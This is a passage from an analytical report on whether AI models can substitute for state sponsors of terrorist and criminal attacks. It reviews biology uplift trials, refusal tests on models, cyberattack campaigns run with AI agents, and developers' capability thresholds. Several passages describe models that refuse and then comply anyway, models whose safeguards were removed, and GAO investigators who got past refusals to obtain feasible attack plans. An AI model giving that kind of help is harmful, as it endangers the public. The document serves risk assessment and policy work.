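The same help might not be enough for Boko Haram to build an unconventional weapon. Its AI teams asked about guns, explosives and attacks, which the group already knew well, so members could often tell whether an answer made sense, and they soon found out whether it worked. They would be less prepared to make a biological weapon than Seiichi Endo of Aum Shinrikyo, who had some training in a related field. They would also need materials and facilities that a chatbot could not provide.

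Some armed groups have a further reason to hold back, whether or not they have a sponsor. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits and supplies, and risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately. This restraint looks fairly weak in Boko Haram's case, because the group has claimed responsibility for abducting schoolchildren and some of its former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

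If Boko Haram turned to such weapons, it would already have paid accounts, a chain of command for technical questions, and experience getting past refusals. It would still need people who knew the science well enough to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and nobody is known to have sent it such experts.

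## Controlled tests of what AI adds for people without training

Former Boko Haram members could describe how they used AI, but they couldn't know how they would have done without it. Researchers can test this with volunteers by giving AI to some and not others. These experiments, called uplift trials, provide the most direct evidence of how far AI can make up for a lack of training.

### How an uplift trial works

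Researchers recruit people with little or no experience and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. If volunteers could choose, the most able or motivated might pick AI, and researchers would credit the model with results that came from the volunteers' own ability or motivation. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly if the groups are large enough.

The comparison group uses the internet without AI. Much of what a chatbot offers is also in search results and videos, so comparing AI users with people who had neither AI nor the internet would exaggerate what AI adds.

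Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so trials use harmless tasks that need some of the same general skills. Volunteers who fail an ordinary procedure would presumably fail a harder one too, but those who succeed may still be years from being able to do weapons work, as recruits to the Soviet institute Vector were.

In good trials, the assessors also don't know which participants had AI, and the organisers announce the main outcome measure in advance. Otherwise the organisers could make dozens of comparisons and report the one that happened to favour AI.

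The three trials described here compared AI only with a search engine, so they do not test whether it can replace a state sponsor. A state that wanted to help a non-state group would send an instructor, who would be much more help than a search engine. A test of whether AI can replace that help would need a third set of participants taught by an expert.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research non-profit, organised it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

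The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so they were probably still better prepared than most members of an armed group. A statistician with no other role in the study assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies' filters for dangerous requests were off, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results. Before being split into groups, all participants took a four-hour course on using AI. Staff taught laboratory safety but gave no technical help, and they blocked email and chat so that participants could not ask friends for help.

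Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks. Three of these, the core tasks, together represented the main stages of making a virus in a laboratory. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which of the supplied materials to use, and they could try as often as they liked.

In some ways these conditions resembled what a generous state sponsor might provide. Both groups had an equipped laboratory, free supplies, wages and no fear of the police, but no experienced teacher.

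Very few people completed all three core tasks, and AI did not visibly help:

| Measure | Result | 95% range, or probability that AI helped |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 with AI (5.2%), 5 of 76 without (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | 1.42 times as likely with AI | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Progress through the steps of a task | Further with AI | 81% to 96%, depending on the task |

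The P value for the core tasks was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the internet group was slightly ahead on the other. The largest difference was on one of the core tasks, which 69% of the AI group completed, compared with 55% of the internet group. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. On the remaining four tasks, the two groups were between two and six percentage points apart.

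Even the 69% to 55% gap was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (P = 0.059). It was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended almost every session, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

### What nine successes can rule out

The main result depends on the nine people who succeeded, four in the AI group and five in the other. One more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other would have reversed it. Because so few people succeeded, the range is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters and also with AI more than doubling them.

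The trial's result is poor evidence that AI adds nothing, because the trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, with so few people succeeding, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial is much better evidence against the very large effect that many people had expected from the models of mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group, or about 21 people, would complete the core tasks, but only four did.

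The virologists in the survey were the furthest off. Their median forecast was that 30% of novices would succeed without AI and 40% with it. People with a record of accurate forecasting, most of whom presumably knew far less virology, predicted 8% and 16%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the difference between the groups could be chance. But it is consistent with what weapons veterans at first told Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which was that terrorists would find the work easy.

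Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller signs of benefit. They combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They chose this analysis after the fact, and the range around the estimate includes no effect, but a gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely.

They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group completed each step. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, but these results are not independent, because someone who starts well on a task counts again at every later step. The statistical model accounts for this by analyzing how far each person got, and it gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped. These probabilities don't measure how much it helped.

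Partial progress is less useful to an attacker than to a student, because an unfinished weapon can't kill anyone. But an armed group could keep working for longer than the trial's eight weeks. If AI gets people through the early stages sooner, some of them might eventually finish, and the trial was too short to test this.

The few successes also seem to have come from unusually able people. In the AI group, 16% completed one of the two hardest core tasks and 18% completed the other. If success on the two tasks were independent, about 3% would have completed both, but 5.2% completed all three core tasks. The same calculation for the internet group gives about 2%, but 6.6% completed all three. The numbers are tiny, but an average over all novices seems to understate what a group could do if it could choose its recruits, as the Islamic State could.

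### Why good answers did not become good laboratory work

Two other studies used the same basic comparison: the small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and a study of computer-based biology tasks by the AI company Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio.

| | Active Site | Los Alamos | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| Setting | Laboratory, eight weeks | Laboratory, about three days per attempt | Computer, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
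| With AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 3 of 5 succeeded first time | Over 17% accuracy |
| Without AI | 6.6% | 1 of 5 | About 5% accuracy |

The Los Alamos result, published in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, appears to favour AI but is weak evidence. With five people in each group, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the successes don't show what novices could do alone. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's final total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

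The Los Alamos researchers called their study a pilot and drew no firm conclusion about the size of the effect. Their most useful observations were about how the help went wrong. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The version used in the pilot mostly avoided such mistakes, but its answers were so long that participants lost time reading them.

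The effect was far larger on the computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer with and without AI. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts working without it.

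In this study, ten people answered most of the written questions, switching between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern instead of at random. The other 47 each typically did one long programming task. The effect is probably too large for these weaknesses alone to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

One exception was a long virology problem on which novices did about equally well with AI (53%) and without it (58%). The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's benefit. Some refusals and a mistake in the instructions also affected the result. If the researchers are right about the paper, AI helped elsewhere mainly by finding and explaining the right document, and a group whose sponsor had already supplied that document would gain much less from AI.

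Written tests also use questions that experts have already worded, whereas a beginner in a laboratory often doesn't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason the models' high test scores did not carry over to laboratory work.

Novices are also poor judges of the answers they receive. When participants in the computer study said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Mistakes matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because a novice may spend days on one before discovering it.

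Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, participants who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which would make sense if they needed to watch someone do the work. On one task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

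Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never sent a photograph of their work, which would have been the easiest way to show a model what was wrong. But people who used AI more, or sent more pictures, did no better on the one task with enough successes to check.

Some specialists think the difficulty of acquiring laboratory skills is overrated. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn that safety assessments that rely on this difficulty may create a false sense of security. The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected one core task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group completed it without a mentor or AI. Video, practice and repeated attempts were evidently enough for many of them. But more than 80% of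 both groups failed the other two core tasks, so a novice who can teach himself one ordinary technique may still fail at the next.

### Newer models

All of these results come from models that are now old. The Los Alamos volunteers used OpenAI's o1. The Active Site group began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 5.2% figure is not a reliable estimate for someone using a model from late 2026.

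Trials of this kind are hard to complete before a model is released. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one organiser's lessons from the trial. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The organiser proposed running new trials about every six months to check the quicker written tests that companies use for each release.

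A better trial would also have to be bigger. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. That is more than three times as many as Active Site recruited.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still describes the findings on laboratory tasks as mixed and says the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. It also points out that a model can be more capable with software that lets it plan its work and use other tools than it is as a plain chatbot. The laboratory trials mostly tested people typing questions into a chatbot, so they would have missed this added capability.

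Forecasters expect slow progress. After learning the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues note, however, that AI's scores on written tests have tended to rise faster than forecasters expected, so these predictions may be too low.

How much newer models help depends on why novices failed in 2025. If they failed because of wrong advice, a more accurate model should help. Novices who did not know what to ask may also do better as they get used to AI and as models begin asking them questions. Poor manual skills and difficulty judging results by sight are harder to fix, because they take practice. The trial showed signs of all three problems, but its results cannot establish how much each one mattered.

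### What models will say

In a faster and cheaper kind of test, researchers ask a model for help with an attack and grade its answers, without using volunteers. This measures how readily the model complies, which is different from what information it can provide or what a person could do with the answer. The difference matters because most people who used models in the Active Site trial failed even though the models' filters were off.

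*AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026), by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, reports on what the group calls the first AI test built specifically around terrorist misuse. The group's researchers put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models and judged that about a third of the answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Peter Bergen's account of the test mistakenly applies that figure to the models rather than the answers. The questions covered many kinds of terrorist activity besides weapons of mass destruction.

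The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases they began by refusing but then gave the content anyway, so counting every answer that opens with a refusal would overstate how safe the models are.

Two of the 27 models, whose safeguards had been deliberately removed, answered nearly everything. They raise the average, but too little to explain how high it is. If every model got the same number of questions and every answer from those two counted as usable help, the share for the other 25 would still be about 28%.

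*Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC Sentinel article about the pilot, explains how the testers decided what counted as help. They used software to run equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the difference between that material and the AI's answers. This is a sensible response to the objection that everything is already online. But the testers called this difference between texts "uplift", whereas in the laboratory trials uplift meant that people actually did better. A third of answers being useful therefore does not mean that a third of attackers would succeed.

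The non-profit calls its figures a conservative minimum because the test was in English, allowed one question with no follow-up, and covered only 26 of 151 kinds of misuse. That is reasonable for how readily models comply, since a persistent user would probably get more help. But the figures are not necessarily a minimum for harm, which also depends on the user's skill and materials.

A larger round of tests in October had a more alarming headline result, with three in five of more than 130 models failing, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That standard is strict, and arguably right for such subjects, but it doesn't distinguish a model that gave one such answer from one that answered everything.

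It is also unclear which models the headline describes. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, a Turkish report based on the CBS story, says the testers removed the models' safeguards before the tests. If so, the figure is weak evidence about the chatbots most people use, though it would still matter for groups that run open-weight models on their own computers.

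In the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what people wrote about their work, so the figure may include some who met a refusal and did not mention it. The questions were also about biology in general terms, which gives less reason for refusal than a plainly stated plan to kill people.

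The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a test closer to a real plot. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each of the four produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. Every time, the investigators met resistance such as refusals or account suspensions, but they got past the safeguards. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

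All four plans involved conventional weapons, and the information in them was not new. GAO was worried about the speed, because it thought putting the same material together would otherwise take weeks or months. That is plausible, but its published summary describes no comparison group doing the same job with a search engine, so the time saved is an estimate. GAO also says the time could vary with the user's experience, and its investigators may well have been better at this than a typical attacker.

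Planning is also only one part of an attack, as programming was only one part of the Yemen cell's work. Attackers who plan faster still have to obtain the materials and avoid the police.

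## Cyberattacks by people without state backing

Most of the work in a cyberattack is writing and running software, which AI models do very well. A hacker doesn't need a laboratory, dangerous materials or many helpers. If AI can replace a state sponsor in any kind of attack, it should be able to do so in a cyberattack.

### The most damaging attacks before AI agents

Governments were behind most of the attacks that broke machinery or caused the largest losses. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and NotPetya, malware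 that destroyed data at companies around the world in June 2017. A White House assessment put the cost of NotPetya at more than $10 billion.

People without a state behind them have also caused very large losses. In 2000 a student in the Philippines, Onel de Guzman, released the ILOVEYOU worm, which infected tens of millions of computers. Rough estimates of the cost ran to billions of dollars, largely from lost working time. In May 2021 a criminal gang called DarkSide attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about five days.

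Terrorist groups have achieved much less. In January 2015, Islamic State supporters calling themselves the CyberCaliphate briefly took over the Twitter account of US Central Command. Later that year, a hacker from Kosovo, Ardit Ferizi, gave Islamic State the personal details of about 1,300 American soldiers and officials, which it published as a list of people to kill. The CyberCaliphate also claimed a much more damaging attack that took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air, but investigators traced it to Russian military intelligence.

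### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. In its September 2026 report, which also described the Yemen weapons cell, the company found criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way. It concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

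| Who | Known staff | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking activist | One person | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached | Stole political parties' donor and member records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Several, apparently working separately | No total given; one theft reached about 200 customers of a single software company | Took over a terabyte of data from another company and demanded a ransom |
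| Chinese-speaking group in Hunan | Several, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Took students' data and citizens' records |
| Russian state-linked spies | Not published | More than 20 organisations | Took hundreds of gigabytes, including officials' email |

The activist's campaign is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim. The activist ran it for a month using AI access stolen from paying customers, and also built a site with tens of millions of leaked records, where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

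The cases are weaker evidence that AI has made individuals as capable as states. Anthropic says that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state-sponsored hackers and smaller criminal groups. But the Russian spies targeted Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, who are presumably better defended than a think tank, and a count of victims doesn't reflect that difference.

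Not all of these people were beginners, either. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and one of the Hunan students had interned at a security company. Skilled amateurs could carry out major breaches before AI agents existed. Lapsus$, a loose group that included British teenagers, broke into several of the world's largest technology companies in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic has no comparison group, so it can't measure how much less the hackers who used Claude would have stolen without it.

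Government agencies have since reported the same change on a larger scale. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It attributed the rise largely to free attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them.

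AI-assisted attacks can increase without an increase in total attacks, because some hackers may have switched to AI from other tools. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws.

The NCSC's judgement that nothing was novel also needs a small qualification. Anthropic agrees that the attacks it saw were of familiar kinds. But the French-speaking activist used a software flaw that nobody had documented before, and the Hunan group's AI found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, work that used to require scarce specialists.

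On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that hackers using AI had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (An executive order tells American agencies to call AI "super intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) The FBI names only two of these sectors, government and law enforcement, and the attacks it describes end in data theft.

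The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) points out that the FBI's warning names no victims and gives no count. The American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

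The NCSC and the FBI can both be right about who benefits, because they were considering attackers with different levels of skill. The NCSC compared the tools that the AI agents use with what working hackers already have, and said they offer nothing that a typical attacker lacked. The FBI was thinking of beginners when it said in a November notice, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that one free program, ARTEX, lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once.

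States use ARTEX too. The security firm CrowdStrike linked it to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations in October, including foreign ministries. Even with AI, the group planted malware at only nine of them, fewer than one in twenty.

### Theft, disruption and deaths

A cyberattack can do mass harm if financial losses count as harm. NotPetya cost far more than any bombing with ordinary explosives is likely to. California's law would still exclude many expensive attacks, because it treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. In the campaigns investigators have documented so far, people still chose the targets.

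The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 have mostly led to stolen data and extortion. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks the NCSC saw also caused downtime. There are no public reports of deaths or wrecked machinery.

Anthropic's explanation of the economics suggests this is because AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff about the same. Suppose a theft would bring in $20,000 and has a 5% chance of succeeding, so an attempt is worth $1,000 on average. A sensible criminal won't bother if the attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labour, but if AI cuts the cost to $200, it becomes profitable on average, and so do thousands of others like it. The result is many more victims, most of them small, and the total loss may be enormous even if no single attack is a catastrophe.

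Cyberattacks can kill indirectly, but investigators often struggle to prove that an attack caused a death. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, one of the hospitals said that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. In 2020, a woman in Germany died after an attack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go elsewhere, but prosecutors concluded that the delay had not been decisive.

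A long power cut in bad weather could kill many more people. Texas officials counted 246 deaths from a winter storm in February 2021, when much of the state lost electricity for days. Some of those people died from the cold or in road accidents, so the power cuts didn't cause all the deaths. The Ukrainian attack also came in winter, but engineers restored power within hours.

### What damaging machinery takes

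To break equipment or disable it for long, attackers need access to a company's computers and knowledge of how the specific plant works, since plants differ. They also need a way to find out what their software will do to real machines. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, which few groups without state backing could have obtained.

Plants also have safety systems and staff who can take over by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. In 2017, hackers got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant but apparently shut the plant down by mistake, which exposed the intrusion. The US Treasury later linked their software to a Russian government research institute, so even attackers with that kind of support can fail at the last stage.

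AI could help with the software and with understanding technical manuals, but it can't supply physical equipment such as a spare centrifuge. An insider needs a sponsor or a model less. Vitek Boden already knew the sewage control system in Queensland, Australia, from working for the company that installed it. In 2000 he used the system to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and rivers.

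Two developments could weaken this barrier. One is that some companies now control thousands of similar devices from one place. The ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that after breaking into an energy company, they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Such an attack would not require separate knowledge of each home. Anthropic doesn't report that they actually controlled any chargers, and criminals trying to extort money have reason to exaggerate.

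The best models are also improving quickly. Two of them recently solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, even though the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Success on a test range doesn't show what would happen to real machinery, but it suggests that the data thefts of 2026 are a poor guide to what hackers could do with next year's tools.

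### Governments that tolerate hackers

Many hackers who receive no orders or money from a state still depend on one to leave them alone. Russia is the best-known example. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that the hackers were in Russia and its government bore some responsibility. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil, at America's request, showing that it could act when it wanted to. Cooperation collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

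A government that could arrest such people and knowingly doesn't is a passive sponsor in Byman's sense. A government may also employ some of the hackers it tolerates. In 2019 the US Treasury said that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian gang that had stolen more than $100 million, was also working for Russia's security service.

State toleration matters most to people who want a long criminal career. The Lapsus$ teenagers lived in a country that enforces its hacking laws, and British police began arresting suspects within months. Someone who plans a single attack and is willing to go to prison for it needs a haven much less. AI reduces the need further by shortening the work. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft found that a Chinese state-aligned group using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to an organisation less than three hours after first targeting it.

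Gangs that a state tolerates also have a reason for restraint, because they could lose that tolerance. They generally avoid Russian victims, and after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown DarkSide announced that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society. A person working alone with downloaded software does not have this reason for restraint.

### Is this the first field where sponsors stop mattering?

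The argument that sponsors no longer matter in cyberattacks is strongest for theft and short disruptions. One person can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations, and no government or company can take the tools back. ARTEX's developer removed the program, one of these tools, from its main public site on 8 October. By late November researchers had counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to legitimate security testers, but the removal did not stop the program from spreading.

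The main counterevidence is that states still carry out most attacks on the most important targets. According to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that hostile states were behind about three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over the past year, and had carried out 200 in five months. But this may reflect motive as much as ability. Spies want access to a power grid in case of war, but thieves have little use for it. The NCSC also judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals.

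States are also adopting AI, so they may keep their lead over individuals, but that lead does not protect a hospital from individual attackers. If a lone criminal can get past the hospital's defences, its patients are at risk, even if a government could have done so more easily.

People therefore largely no longer need state sponsorship to steal data or disrupt businesses, but AI is only part of the reason, because de Guzman and Lapsus$ did so with neither AI nor a state sponsor. AI has allowed more people to carry out these attacks and each of them to hit more victims. For attacks that destroy machinery or cause long blackouts, a state's engineers and test equipment still appear to matter a great deal, and no individual or independent group is publicly known to have carried out such an attack with AI.

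## Which attackers the threat models should describe

AI companies can't withhold everything their models contain about biology, chemistry or computer security, because most people who ask have good reasons. They try to withhold what would matter to an attacker, so they need some idea of who that attacker is. Their published rules on weapons mostly describe either someone with little training or a well-funded team working on something new, but many of the people who have sought unconventional weapons without a state's help fit neither description.

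### What the companies' thresholds describe

Leading developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in effect from July, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a known type of weapon. The higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work.

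OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, had separate levels for amateurs and experts, but the September 2025 version has only one level.

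| | Less capable attackers | More capable attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, known type of weapon. Triggers filters on dangerous requests, exemptions only for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs, new type of weapon. Triggers at least the same protections for more kinds of request, and advice to policymakers |
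| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background, known type of threat. No release without sufficient safeguards | Experts, highly dangerous new threat. Safeguards during development as well |
| Google (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources. Triggers security measures and a safety review before release | No separate level |

States are less prominent in Anthropic's policy than they used to be. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to the policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026). The current threshold describes a team by its money and training, regardless of who funds it. This suits the question of sponsorship better because a private group could also fit the description. Aum Shinrikyo would have fit only part of it, since it had the millions of dollars but not the PhDs.

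For the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends more protection against a state-like team than it has promised to provide. It recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic does promise to keep at least its existing level of protection at both chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

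OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures it against the best AI models of 2023. This prevents the total help available from growing enormously through a series of models that each add too little to last year's to look dangerous. California's law is more lenient because it excludes information that is already public.

OpenAI's definition of High is also vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the current version, points out that the wording could mean helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. Whether a success rate like the 5% in the Active Site trial is alarming depends on how many novices would try, which the threshold leaves out.

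OpenAI defines its High threshold for cyberattacks by what the model can do, such as carrying out a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets, without specifying who is using it. That makes sense when software carries out most of the attack. OpenAI has since announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Threat models for biology need more detail about the user, because an answer that is useless to one person may be decisive for another.

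### Two papers about attackers

Two papers posted in August 2026 address this gap. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* examines how small wars might make terrorism worse. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) considers how a developer should describe an attacker before releasing an open-weight model. Zhang's paper began as a master's project at Tsinghua University.

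Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the relevant field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would specify these before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their methods before a trial. Otherwise a company could run its tests first and then decide that the results applied only to attackers it was not worried about.

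The attributes also distinguish groups that a label like "terrorist" lumps together. Aum had plenty of money and little patience, while al-Qaeda had a small budget and was about to lose its protected site. A model that saved months of work would have mattered more to al-Qaeda in 2001 than one that saved money.

State sponsorship is not one of the six attributes, which is reasonable because a sponsor mostly affects those attributes by sending money or sheltering a group. But none of the six covers whether attackers want mass casualties or whether anyone restrains them. Two groups could therefore have identical profiles even if one had a sponsor that feared retaliation and the other had no sponsor.

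The conflict paper does cover how often people attack, and it also has something to say about sponsors. It describes three routes by which conflict could increase the harm from terrorism:

- **Skills from war zones.** Veterans and their students learn how to use technology under real conditions. The paper's example is Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. It judges that this route probably makes attacks more likely to succeed but not more frequent.
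- **AI-assisted planning.** This probably increases both the number of attacks and their chance of success. The obstacles to carrying out an attack limit how much worse each one becomes.
- **AI-assisted coordination.** States have spent decades building networks of allied groups through training, weapons and money, and AI might shorten that. The evidence is thin, and this is the route in which the paper has least confidence.

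The third route could strengthen sponsors, since a state could use AI to recruit and direct its clients more easily. The first route shows that a group can gain practical skill without help from a government or a chatbot. According to the paper, what has spread from war zones so far "is human skill, not AI knowledge".

Its judgements give only the direction of each change. If AI will probably make attacks more successful, the success rate could rise from 2% to 3% or from 2% to 30%. Researchers could help narrow that range by testing people who resemble each kind of attacker Zhang profiles. The two papers are more useful together, because researchers could use Zhang's to decide whom to test and the other to estimate how many such people there are.

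### Attempts, success and harm

The conflict paper uses a standard formula:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Different factors affect each part. A sponsor's restraint mainly reduces attempts with the worst weapons, while its engineers would raise the chance of success. AI could affect all three parts.

An invented example shows why the chance of success needs breaking down further. Suppose success requires knowledge, materials and good organisation, and a group has a 0.1 chance of having the first, 0.1 of the second and 0.2 of the third. If these are independent, its chance of success is

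0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002

or one in 500. If AI raises the knowledge figure to 0.5, the chance becomes 0.01, or one in 100. Perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.02, or one in 50, because the group would still probably lack materials or organisation. A developer could truthfully report a fivefold or tenfold uplift, and a sceptic could truthfully reply that 98% of such groups would fail even with perfect advice.

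Knowledge, materials and organisation are unlikely to be independent of one another in real groups. Suppose that among 100 groups, the ten with the necessary knowledge are also the ten with materials, and all ten are well organised. Then ten groups succeed, although multiplying the averages gives only 0.2 successful groups. In that extreme case, giving every group perfect knowledge would change nothing, because every group with materials and good organisation already had it. The more these advantages cluster in the same groups, the higher the danger before AI and the less AI adds.

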